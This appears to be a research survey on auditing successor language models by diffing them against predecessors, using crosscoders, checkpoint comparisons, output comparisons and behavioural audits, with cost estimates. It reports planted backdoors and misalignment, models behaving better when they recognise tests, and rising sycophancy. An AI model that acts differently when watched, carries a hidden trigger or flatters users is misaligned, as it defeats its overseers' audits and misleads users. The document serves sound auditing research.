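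A diff can also miss differences that appear only during long tasks. Kassem and colleagues cut their texts off at 1,024 tokens, but a successor that works for hours with software tools may reach states that no short text produces. If its predecessor couldn't do such work, the earlier audit didn't cover those states either.

Auditors can choose better text for the comparison. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran both models on all the answers, so the comparison included the kind of text each model tends to produce. This technique doesn't require shared weights. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* uses agents that write their own prompts, because a fixed set may miss rare differences. Neither approach is likely to find a behavior that appears only in response to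 a specific, hard-to-guess string.

### What the dictionary and the chosen layer leave out

Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders for Llama and Qwen left about 18% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so differences that lie in that remainder cannot appear on the auditor's list.

A dangerous difference could easily fit into a remainder of that size. Kumar measured how much of the activations' variance came from the difference between the original model and the one with the backdoor. When the backdoor was added with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, the share was 0.64% at layer 14 of 32 and 5.33% at layer 26. The crosscoder left out a share of the Llama and Qwen activations' variance more than 28 times as large as that 0.64%. These are very different models, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it means that a high explained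 variance gives little reassurance about any particular behaviour. In Gemma, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour over whole answers as the dictionary did.

The choice of layer can hide differences too. Minder and colleagues, Kassem and colleagues, and Jiralerspong and Bricken all compared middle layers. The usual reason is that these layers seem to hold the richest representations. However, the Minder and Kassem papers both cite earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly changed the upper layers, and Kumar's figures also rise with depth. If both models recognise a test at the middle layer, but only the new one turns this into a decision at a later layer, comparing the middle layers won't reveal the decision.

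### Why small changes lose out in training

To find out how often a diff misses something, researchers need to know what it should have found. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) notes that this ground truth is rarely available. Researchers therefore introduce a known difference, usually by fine-tuning one copy of a model.

Crosscoders do surprisingly badly on some of these tests because of their loss. Suppose a concept has strength 10 in both models, and fine-tuning adds a new one with strength 0.5 to the second model. Leaving out the shared concept adds 10² + 10² = 200 to the squared error on that token, while leaving out the new one adds 0.25. The new concept is also rare, so it matters even less over the whole training text. BatchTopK limits how many latents can fire, and training uses nearly all of them for concepts that the models share.

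The Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for this problem, adds a term for the difference between the two activations:

$$L_\Delta=\Big\|(a^B-a^A)-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

In the example, the common concept cancels out of $a^B-a^A$ if it has the same direction in both models, which leaves only the new concept to explain. *N* is the set of non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The sum excludes the shared latents, so they can't absorb the difference, but they are allowed to fire more often so that they can handle what the models have in common. The new term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

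Answers written by the two models make up about 20 million of the 200 million tokens in the training text. The effects of fine-tuning should be most visible in these answers.

### Results on ten planted behaviours

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Six had emergent misalignment from training on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, with one Llama and one Qwen model for each subject. Two had learned false beliefs from synthetic documents, one that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban and the other about how to bake cakes. One gave hints about the secret word "gold" without saying it, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers.

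A method succeeded if it produced a latent that fired on relevant text and changed the behaviour when steered. The table compares the Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder that has designated shared latents and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, one allowing 200 active latents and the other 400.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
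|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misalignment in Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False beliefs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total of 5 comes from the behaviours that Kassem and colleagues list for that crosscoder, although they give its total as 4 elsewhere. In the failures, a method missed a behaviour that was there, although they call these "false positives".

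The older crosscoders missed the misalignment in all three Llama models and found it in all three Qwen models, although the harmful advice covered the same subjects. An auditor would have had no warning, because the BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents, which missed the behaviour, reconstructed the activations better than the Delta-Crosscoder, which found it. They explained 81.6% and 80.5% of the variance respectively on the Llama models, and 77.7% and 72.7% for the false beliefs about cakes.

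The Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score somewhat overstates its success. In the test with a planted liking for cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and steering the original model made it bring up animals in general. The researchers also knew what they had planted, and they normally included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. The results were much the same when they left these data out in two of the settings, which is encouraging for an auditor who has no access to them.

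In a further test, GPT-5.2 had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from a latent's five strongest examples and two steered answers. It identified the secret word perfectly and did about as well on misalignment and false beliefs as an agent that could question the model interactively. It did worse on the liking for cats. This was a fairer test of whether the evidence is readable, but GPT-5.2 saw only latents the researchers had already selected.

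An auditor can't directly apply this method to a successor retrained from scratch, because the two models' activations don't share coordinates. If they first translated the old model's activations with a stitching map, the map's errors would become part of the difference. If the map missed 20% of the variance, that error would obscure a behaviour that accounts for 1%.

The reserved latents carry over, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC already has them. Kassem and colleagues write that DFCs don't solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning either, but they report no results for a DFC.

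### Other tests with a known difference

Crosscoders seem to do even worse on Kumar's backdoor test. Kumar scored each latent by how well its strongest firings identified prompts with the trigger. An SAE trained on the differences between the two models' activations had a latent that scored about 0.40 at every layer tested. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.022 or less, except at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.235.

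The highest possible score is 0.40, because the scoring rule counts a latent as active on at most 5% of the samples (125 of 2,500), and therefore on at most a quarter of the 500 that contain the trigger. The crosscoder's scores under this rule are suspiciously low, since a latent that fired on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. At three layers of the fully fine-tuned model, the best latent scored zero, so no latent counted as active on any prompt with the trigger.

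The most likely explanation is that this crosscoder had hardly learned anything. Kumar trained it with an L1 penalty on 250,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of what other researchers used. The test is therefore good evidence for subtracting activations when two models share coordinates, but we can't infer much from it about what a well-trained crosscoder would miss.

Other tests went better, including Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' diff of a sleeper agent. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) looks for a skill that a model learned through reinforcement learning. In tests of how well the crosscoders could transfer the behaviour, standard crosscoders raised correct tool use by an average of 32.9 percentage points in one model and 8.9 in the other, while DFCs raised it by 30.5 and 6.1. The smaller spillover into the second model with DFCs was not statistically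 significant (p = 0.12). The average reconstruction error was the same for both designs to three decimal places, so it could not be used to predict how they would differ in behaviour.

Blatant phrases and trained skills are probably easier to find than the unusual differences auditors look for. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* concludes that existing comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate those differences. One of its methods subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the strongest direction of change. For a successor retrained from scratch, this would mostly measure the difference between two random starting points.

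All these tests use models that share a lineage. No one appears to have published a blind test of whether a crosscoder can find a behaviour planted in one of two separately trained language models. Wu and Che's test with hidden objectives came closest, but it was not blind.

A proper test would not be hard to set up. One team would fine-tune a hidden behaviour into one of two unrelated open models, and a second team would try to find it from the diff. The second team should also get some pairs with no planted behaviour, so that the test measures false alarms as well as misses.

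### Whether a diff has to be complete

Jiralerspong and Bricken call their diff a "high-recall pre-screening tool", to be used alongside behavioural evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and don't claim that it finds everything. This position is reasonable, since every other audit method misses things too. But they measured recall only in their toy model, and the older crosscoders found only four to six of the ten behaviours that Kassem and colleagues looked for in real models.

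With recall that low, an empty list proves little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a successor has a dangerous new behaviour, and the diff would find it half the time. If the diff finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9}\approx5.3\%$$

Other methods can reduce it further if they catch what the diff misses:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{diff misses})\times P(\text{tests miss}\mid\text{diff misses})$$

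If the diff and the behavioural tests each miss half of all dangerous behaviours, a quarter will get past both when the misses are independent, but the tests add nothing when both methods miss the same behaviours. Both are likely to miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because neither the comparison text nor the test prompts will contain the trigger.

Verifying what the crosscoder flags removes false alarms, but it can't reveal a behaviour that the crosscoder missed. The auditor therefore also has to test areas where the diff is likely to miss differences.

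The auditor has to test the successor directly for flaws that both models have, without treating the predecessor as normal. If an old verdict depends on a shared latent, the auditor has to steer that latent in the new model and check that it still has the same effect. The prompts should include long tasks and unusual situations that the comparison text lacked, and someone who did not help assemble that text should choose them. At least one test has to measure the successor's behaviour without using the crosscoder's latents, since any test that starts from them will miss whatever the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

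## Comparing training stages or outputs instead

An auditor can avoid matching the internals of two unrelated models. One way is to diff the successor against earlier stages of its own training, with which it shares weights. Another is to compare only the two models' outputs, which requires no knowledge of their internals.

### Starting from the successor's own base model

In the first approach, the auditor examines the successor's base model as if it had no predecessor, then diffs each stage of post-training against the one before. The models in each comparison share a lineage, so the auditor can use one SAE for several stages.

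Comparing training stages requires a full audit of the base model, because none of the diffs in the series will show a flaw that the model picked up in pretraining. The base model is awkward to audit because it continues text in whatever voice fits the text and has no settled way of behaving as an assistant. An outside auditor would also need intermediate checkpoints from the developer.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has the clearest published example of the diffing step, a comparison of an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about as well on others. They then ran both checkpoints on several sets of prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose between the two.

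Four of these sets tempt the model to misbehave, such as by blackmailing someone. A latent for fake or suspicious content had risen most in two of them, and a latent for machine-generated text had risen most in a third. In one set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about a test couldn't have caused the rise. The top-ten lists also included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons after field names, so someone had to pick out the relevant ones.

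Anthropic then checked whether these latents affected behaviour. On 100 of the tempting prompts, the final model said over 80% of the time that it suspected a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers suppressed 14 directions, including four latents from the diff. Suppressing each one made the model mention a test less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8% or 9% at most. Suppressing ten random latents by the same amount never caused misbehaviour.

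The model therefore seems to have behaved well on these tests partly because it recognised them. The effect was limited, since the four latents only weakly predicted which of an earlier checkpoint's answers would go wrong. Even so, the diff gave the auditors a reason to trust their behavioural tests less, which few published diffs have done.

Anthropic repeated the ranking for Claude Opus 4.5, but the results were harder to interpret. Latents for storytelling rose on three tests of serious misbehaviour, perhaps because the model had come to treat the scenarios as fiction, though Anthropic calls the significance unclear. The researchers also monitored selected latents related to evaluation awareness and deception during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial rise.

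Neither ranking involves the predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 might have gone through the same change during its own post-training, and comparing Sonnet 4.5's checkpoints can't rule that out.

### Following latents through pretraining

A crosscoder can extend this approach back into pretraining. The researcher treats checkpoints from one training run as separate models, so each latent has a decoder vector for every checkpoint. If the vector starts near zero and later grows, the growth shows roughly when the model began to use the latent.

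*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) did this for the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, most of them from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. Some latents already existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and then usually persisted.

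Around the same step, most latents rotated to nearly right angles from their old directions. The crosscoder could still track them because it doesn't require a concept to keep the same direction.

More complex latents tended to appear later in training. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated pattern mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The tendency was moderate, with a correlation of 0.31 between Claude's complexity ratings of 100 latents and the time at which each latent peaked.

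Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They also replaced decoder length with a measure of what each latent does. Let $E_i^A$ be the amount by which removing latent *i* weakens checkpoint A's preference for the correct word in a grammar test. The latent's score for checkpoint B is then

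$$\frac{|E_i^B|}{|E_i^A|+|E_i^B|}$$

A score near 1 means the latent matters for the test only at checkpoint B. The formula has the same form as the relative decoder norm, but a latent that has no effect on the answers scores nothing, even if its decoder vector is long.

Pythia's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects passed 90% by 4 billion training tokens and then levelled off. But the latents behind it kept changing, which an auditor could not have seen from the accuracy alone. Early on, many of the important latents detected particular word fragments. By 286 billion tokens, more of them detected grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs.

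Building these histories for large models takes a lot of computation and memory. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that their crosscoders took 6 hours on one graphics processor for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Ge and colleagues note that memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

Dating a capability from a model's answers takes less work but can give too late a date. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the final activation of an early Pythia checkpoint on the words "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint's own output weights, which turn activations into predictions, ranked "is" above "are", but the finished model's output weights ranked "are" higher from the same activation. The checkpoint already represented the plural subject but couldn't yet express it in its predictions. This gap appeared early in pretraining, so it may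 matter less for later stages.

Bayazit and colleagues took each set of checkpoints from a single run so that no change could come from a different tokenizer, data mixture or training objective. Those are among the differences that matter to an auditor comparing a successor with its predecessor. The successor's history might show that a latent for recognising tests appeared three quarters of the way through pretraining, but the predecessor may have had one too. The auditor could build a second history for the predecessor, if its checkpoints still exist, but would then face the original problem of matching latents between two unrelated runs.

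### Describing differences in what the models write

To compare outputs, the auditor gives both models the same prompts and looks for systematic differences in their answers. This needs only ordinary access to the models, so outsiders can do it too.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests two ways of comparing models' outputs on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A clustering program then groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

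The second method runs all the answers through a separate "reader" model with its own SAE. It selects the latents that fire on many more of one model's answers than the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses. Because both sets of answers pass through the same SAE, the method doesn't require matching the internals of the models that wrote them.

A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model it was supposed to describe. The frequency *f* is the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies. The accuracy *a* is the share of those on which it picks the right model. Earlier work in effect combined the two into

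$$f\,(2a-1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor would usually care much more about the first, so it helps to report frequency and accuracy separately.

The two methods did about equally well. On a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

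Both methods failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. The model's answers to the test prompts never stated this assumption. Both methods instead reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning but not the behaviour the researchers had planted.

They also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whose differences nobody had documented. Both methods found that the preview version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

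*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) had earlier reported a clearer advantage for the SAE. The SAE found larger differences than the language-model baselines, which cost two to eight times as much. The later comparison used an improved baseline and different measures, which may explain why the advantage disappeared.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, to 1,000 chat prompts. Each generation gave more nuanced answers than the last, mentioning trade-offs or criticisms, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models offered personalised follow-ups. No published crosscoder diff covers such a long series of releases.

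The choice of reader can limit what the SAE method finds. The one Jiang and colleagues used had 65,536 latents but labels for only 61,521. They suggest the other labels are missing because Goodfire, the company that supplied the reader, had removed many harmful features. A safety auditor may need exactly those features.

Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 using a method that goes slightly deeper than the text. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the two models' scores:

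$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

An α of 0 gives the new model, −1 gives the old one, and 1 doubles the new model's difference from the old one. Amplification made the model identify scenarios as tests more often and earlier. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to the training against sycophancy. The method could expose behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary samples. But both models must score the same list of tokens, so the method wouldn't work directly on a successor with a new tokenizer.

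### Behavioural audits of successive models

In a behavioural audit, the auditor chooses a trait in advance and scores each model on it. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) did this for sycophancy in eight models from three generations of Gemini. The 350 prompts included demands for praise, false claims backed by supposed expertise, and requests to approve of bad conduct. Each model answered under three conditions: no extra instruction, a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and a longer reasoning procedure. A Gemini model rated the 8,830 answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic).

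Without extra instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, so a trait that was under control in one generation can return in the next. The least sycophantic Gemini 3 model then scored 1.42 across all three conditions, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Whether a model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in its sycophancy score, so repeating a refusal test at each release would have missed most of the change.

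The exact scores may be unreliable because the main judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also scored best, and the five human raters were Keough, three relatives and one other acquaintance. However, the judge rated its own generation slightly more harshly than the others, so bias towards its own generation probably doesn't explain the rise in Gemini 2.5.

Developers run such comparisons too. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's automated sycophancy audit, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale where 10 is worst, with about 4,000 investigations per model. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to discouraging or moralising answers, a change that a test for sycophancy alone would have missed.

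A model's outputs can also change in the opposite direction from its abilities. In results that Anthropic quotes, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, answering without reasoning, spontaneously mentioned a test in 12.7% of scenarios, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better. An auditor who compared only the spontaneous remarks might have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

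### A successor that has become more sycophantic

Suppose a developer trains a new model from scratch, and it gives in to mistaken users more often than its predecessor did. The GPT-4o update caused a similar change in behavior.

A crosscoder trained on both models could easily miss an increase in sycophancy. Both models can flatter, so the crosscoder would probably represent flattery with shared latents. Even if the concept were twice as strong in the successor, the relative decoder norm would be only 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, far from the usual cut-offs for an exclusive latent. The auditor could train the crosscoder without suspecting sycophancy, but would need to suspect it before searching tens of thousands of shared latents for it. An exclusive latent might appear if the successor had developed a form of flattery that its predecessor lacked.

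A diff of the successor's training stages could help explain the behaviour. Anthropic included sycophancy prompts in both of its rankings. In Sonnet 4.5, latents for factual explanation rose. In Opus 4.5, a latent for hedging rose and one for expressing appreciation and empathy fell, which Anthropic reads as signs of declining sycophancy. In the imagined successor, the auditor would look for the reverse, then suppress the latents to see whether the flattery stopped. The auditor would need to include suitable prompts from the start.

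This method fails if the sycophancy arose before post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from the training histories of 30 open models. They wrote a verdict on a moral question as the model's own answer, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps after instruction data was added late in pretraining. From base model to final model, the typical change across 29 training histories was only 11 points, up or down.

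For example, the predecessor's excess might be 20 points in its base model and 30 after post-training, while the successor's is 50 points in both. The successor would then give in much more often than its predecessor, but a diff between the successor's base and post-trained versions would show no change. The auditor would have to find the problem when auditing the base model.

Comparing outputs is the most direct way to detect the change. An open-ended comparison could reveal that the successor agrees with users more, even if nobody had thought of sycophancy, but only if the prompts give it opportunities to do so. If users state a mistaken opinion in 2% of 1,000 ordinary prompts, and the successor's rate of giving in is 30 percentage points higher, the models will differ on only six prompts, which may be too few for the clustering step to detect. A targeted audit avoids this problem because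 every prompt invites sycophancy, and it also measures the size of the change. But somebody has to choose sycophancy as a trait to test.

The targeted audit should also use more than the questions on which the predecessor failed. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base by different routes give in to pressure on different questions, even when their average rates are similar. For Tülu-3 8B, they tried to improve on predictions of which questions would sway the final model that were based on its answers without pressure. Using the checkpoint after preference training, a late stage that teaches the model which answers people prefer, removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a sibling model from the same base removed only 19%. A predecessor with a different base would presumably predict the successor's failures no better than a sibling would.

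If the successor's outputs are more sycophantic, the auditor can use its checkpoints to find out when this began and which answers to examine most closely. For the larger Tülu-3 70B, Huang and Cai used the preceding training stage to pick the questions on which the final model would give in most. The picks were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% when they used a sibling model.

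## How much of an audit has to be repeated

Reviewing only the differences is worthwhile if it takes much less work than auditing the successor from scratch. That depends on how much of the earlier audit the auditor can reuse, which varies from step to step.

| Step | What the auditor can keep | What the auditor has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | The text, and any stored activations of the old model | Run the new model on the text |
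| Train dictionaries | Code, settings, perhaps the old dictionary as a start | Train on the new model's activations |
| Label latents | Old labels, after checking them | Label every latent without a match |
| Trace circuits | Old circuits, as guesses | Trace them in the new model |
| Verify by intervention | Prompts and scoring instructions | Steer the new model |
| Run behavioural tests | Prompts and scoring instructions | Test the new model |

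### What carries over at each step

The auditor needs activations from both models on the same text, and only the old model's can be stored in advance. In *Gemma Scope*, which describes a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. However, activations for 8 billion tokens from one position in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. The auditor would also have to run the old model again on any text added to cover the successor's new abilities.

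The old dictionary can at best give training a head start. The auditor could start from a translated SAE, as Chen and colleagues did, or freeze the old dictionary, as Ognev and colleagues did, but both methods still require training on the new model's activations.

Labels are more reusable, but each one belongs to a latent in a particular dictionary. If the auditor trains a new crosscoder, its latents are new even for the old model, and the auditor has to match them to the labelled ones. If the new crosscoder overlapped with the old SAE as little as Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs for Llama 3 8B did with each other, about 70% of the old labels would have no matching latent. The auditor could avoid much of this loss by keeping the old dictionary and training a second one on what the old one fails to reconstruct, much as Wu and Che did.

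An audit may also produce probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and applied them to translated activations from one with 160 million. Across eight yes-or-no classification tasks, probes that used the whole activation were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE latents were nearly as accurate after retraining, and even without retraining they did better than randomly chosen latents on most tasks. Both models had the same training data, so an auditor of a less closely related successor would have to check every probe before relying on it.

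Circuits carry over least. The evidence that separately trained models share them is weak, and the tools for tracing them must also be retrained. One such tool, the transcoder, imitates the computation of one component of a layer using a few latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders trained for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, but cross-layer transcoders, which can follow a computation through several layers, only for the two smallest models. Without special measures, the computation needed for multi-layer tools grows with the square of the number of layers.

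The auditor can reuse the methods for interventions and behavioural tests but has to obtain new results. For example, when Anthropic repeated its ranking of latents for Opus 4.5, the top-ranked latents differed from those for Sonnet 4.5. The auditor also needs to check the old prompts, because any published ones may have entered the successor's training data.

### What the Llama and Qwen diff cost

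In Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments, collecting activations from a pair of models took about 24 hours on three H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Training each crosscoder took about 24 hours on one H100. Together that is about 96 chip-hours, which would cost less than $300 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

Labelling took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment, nearly four for each of the 131,072 latents. At an assumed 2 cents a query, this would cost $10,000, more than 30 times as much as the chips. These figures exclude preliminary experiments and tuning.

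If Qwen were the successor and Llama its audited predecessor, the auditor could either diff the two or start again with an ordinary SAE trained on Qwen. The table shows the estimated work for each option. The estimates assume that an SAE of the same size takes half as much computing as the crosscoder, since it covers one model instead of two. They also assume that Claude would flag latents at the same rate throughout the dictionary as it did in the exclusive parts, where it flagged 602 of 13,106 latents.

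| | Fresh audit of Qwen | Diff with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours to collect activations | 36 | 72 |
| Chip-hours to train the dictionary | 12 | 24 |
| Labelling queries | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged latents to review | about 6,000 | about 600 |

The diff takes twice as much computing as auditing the new model alone, because the auditor has to train a dictionary on the new model and process the old one as well. The diff reduces work only in labelling and review, which take a tenth of the effort because only a tenth of the dictionary is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not reduce the labelling, because they labelled the shared latents too.

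The saving in review would matter most, because review takes experts' time. Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity test takes 33 answers per model for each latent, so testing 600 latents in their own model would produce about 20,000 answers, and testing 6,000 about 200,000. Their fuller test of the latent for CCP alignment used 30 prompts at 17 strengths, or 510 answers. Another model can score the answers, but somebody has to decide what a confirmed effect means for safety.

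An auditor looking only for new dangers could skip Llama's exclusive latents and review just the 251 flagged for Qwen. But a safeguard that the successor had lost, such as a latent for refusing dangerous requests, would appear on the old model's list.

### Checking the shared latents

The tenfold saving assumes that the auditor can leave the shared latents alone. Suppose instead that confirming an old verdict on a shared latent takes a fraction *k* of the work of a new review. If a share *e* of the flagged latents is exclusive, the diff takes the following share of the work of a full review:

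$$e+(1-e)\,k$$

| Share of flagged latents that are exclusive | No checks on shared latents | Each check takes a quarter of a review | Each check takes half of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 30% | 30% | 48% | 65% |

It is hard to justify leaving a shared latent unchecked if a safety verdict depends on it, because a concept can have different effects in two models. Checking an inherited label may take most of the original work. If Jiralerspong and Bricken used one query to write each label and the other three or so to test it, checking an inherited label would still take about three quarters of the queries. Confirming a verdict should save more work, because the auditor already has the prompts and knows which effect to look for.

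Checking a random sample would take less work but could miss some changed verdicts. If the auditor checks 300 of the roughly 5,400 flagged shared latents and every old verdict still holds, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the verdicts have changed. That could still be about 54 latents, and a change in just one may be enough to make the model unsafe.

### False alarms and larger models

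False alarms increase the share of latents that need a full review. If the crosscoder lists a shared concept as exclusive to one model, the auditor reviews it from scratch, which the diff was meant to avoid. If the concept appears on both models' lists, the auditor reviews it twice.

If each latent took an hour to review, one person would need 15 weeks to go through all 602 flagged latents and find the five that Jiralerspong and Bricken present. Each further training run to catch what the first one missed would add another list of latents to label and review.

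An auditor who is willing to miss some differences can shorten the list by reserving fewer latents for each model. With 1% reserved per model instead of 5%, the same flagging rate would give about 120 latents to review, but the 1% crosscoder missed the narrower political latents.

Frontier models need larger dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues used 1 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. If a current model needs 10 million and the proportions from the Llama and Qwen diff still hold, labelling the whole dictionary would take about 38 million queries. The exclusive parts would contain 1 million latents, of which Claude would flag about 46,000. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person about 23 years. If only 1% of the dictionary were exclusive, as in the diff of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the review would take a little over two years. These figures cover only one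 layer of each model.

At that scale, AI models would have to do most of the reviewing, which weakens the case for auditing by difference. If an AI reviewer is cheap and reliable enough for 46,000 latents, a developer could probably also afford to have it review the roughly 460,000 that Claude would flag in the whole dictionary. A full review would avoid the risk of trusting old verdicts. The case for a diff is strongest when review is expensive, but false alarms also do the most damage then.

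### Google DeepMind did the work twice

Google DeepMind has built a full set of dictionaries for each of two successive model generations. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total, on every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. This took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations.

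A year later, McDougall and colleagues did the same for Gemma 3, covering every layer of five models with up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and trained more than 1 trillion parameters.

McDougall and colleagues mainly reused know-how from the earlier work. They adapted its code and tutorial and largely kept its training method. They used the same learning rate and divided the work for single-layer dictionaries among chips in the same way. But they initialized the dictionaries for the pretrained models randomly and trained them on Gemma 3's activations.

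McDougall and colleagues reused dictionaries within the Gemma 3 generation. They started the chat models' dictionaries from those of the corresponding pretrained models, which sped up training and made the two directly comparable. They also started the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones for the same model. The release includes crosscoders, but these connect different layers of one model, not Gemma 2 with Gemma 3.

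McDougall and colleagues do not state whether Gemma 3's pretraining began from random weights. But they trained dictionaries on a layer numbered 53 in Gemma 3's 27B model, and Gemma 2's 27B model has only 46 layers, so the new model can't simply be the old one after more training.

This is good evidence of what a well-resourced team does, but it doesn't prove that reuse was impossible. McDougall and colleagues do not report trying to start from the Gemma 2 dictionaries. They had a reason to begin again, because they were using a newer technique, Matryoshka training, which according to Google DeepMind finds more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in the first set. They were also building a research tool, so they had no earlier safety verdicts to preserve.

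An auditor may face the same choice, because keeping an old dictionary preserves its labels but also its flaws. The tools may also go out of use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

### What the EU's code lets developers carry over

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

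Signatories have to complete a full risk assessment before they release a model, but they don't have to repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate. This exemption covers earlier assessments of the same model. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run, so the exemption should apply to a successor made by further post-training, but not to one retrained from scratch. A recital in the code has broader wording, which a developer might cite to justify reusing an assessment of a different model.

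The code's explicit provision for different models concerns those that are "similarly safe or safer". To use it, the developer first needs a safe reference model. This is normally a model that has passed the full assessment and whose report the EU's AI Office has received. The developer must know the model well, which the code assumes for the developer's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

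- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in features such as architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

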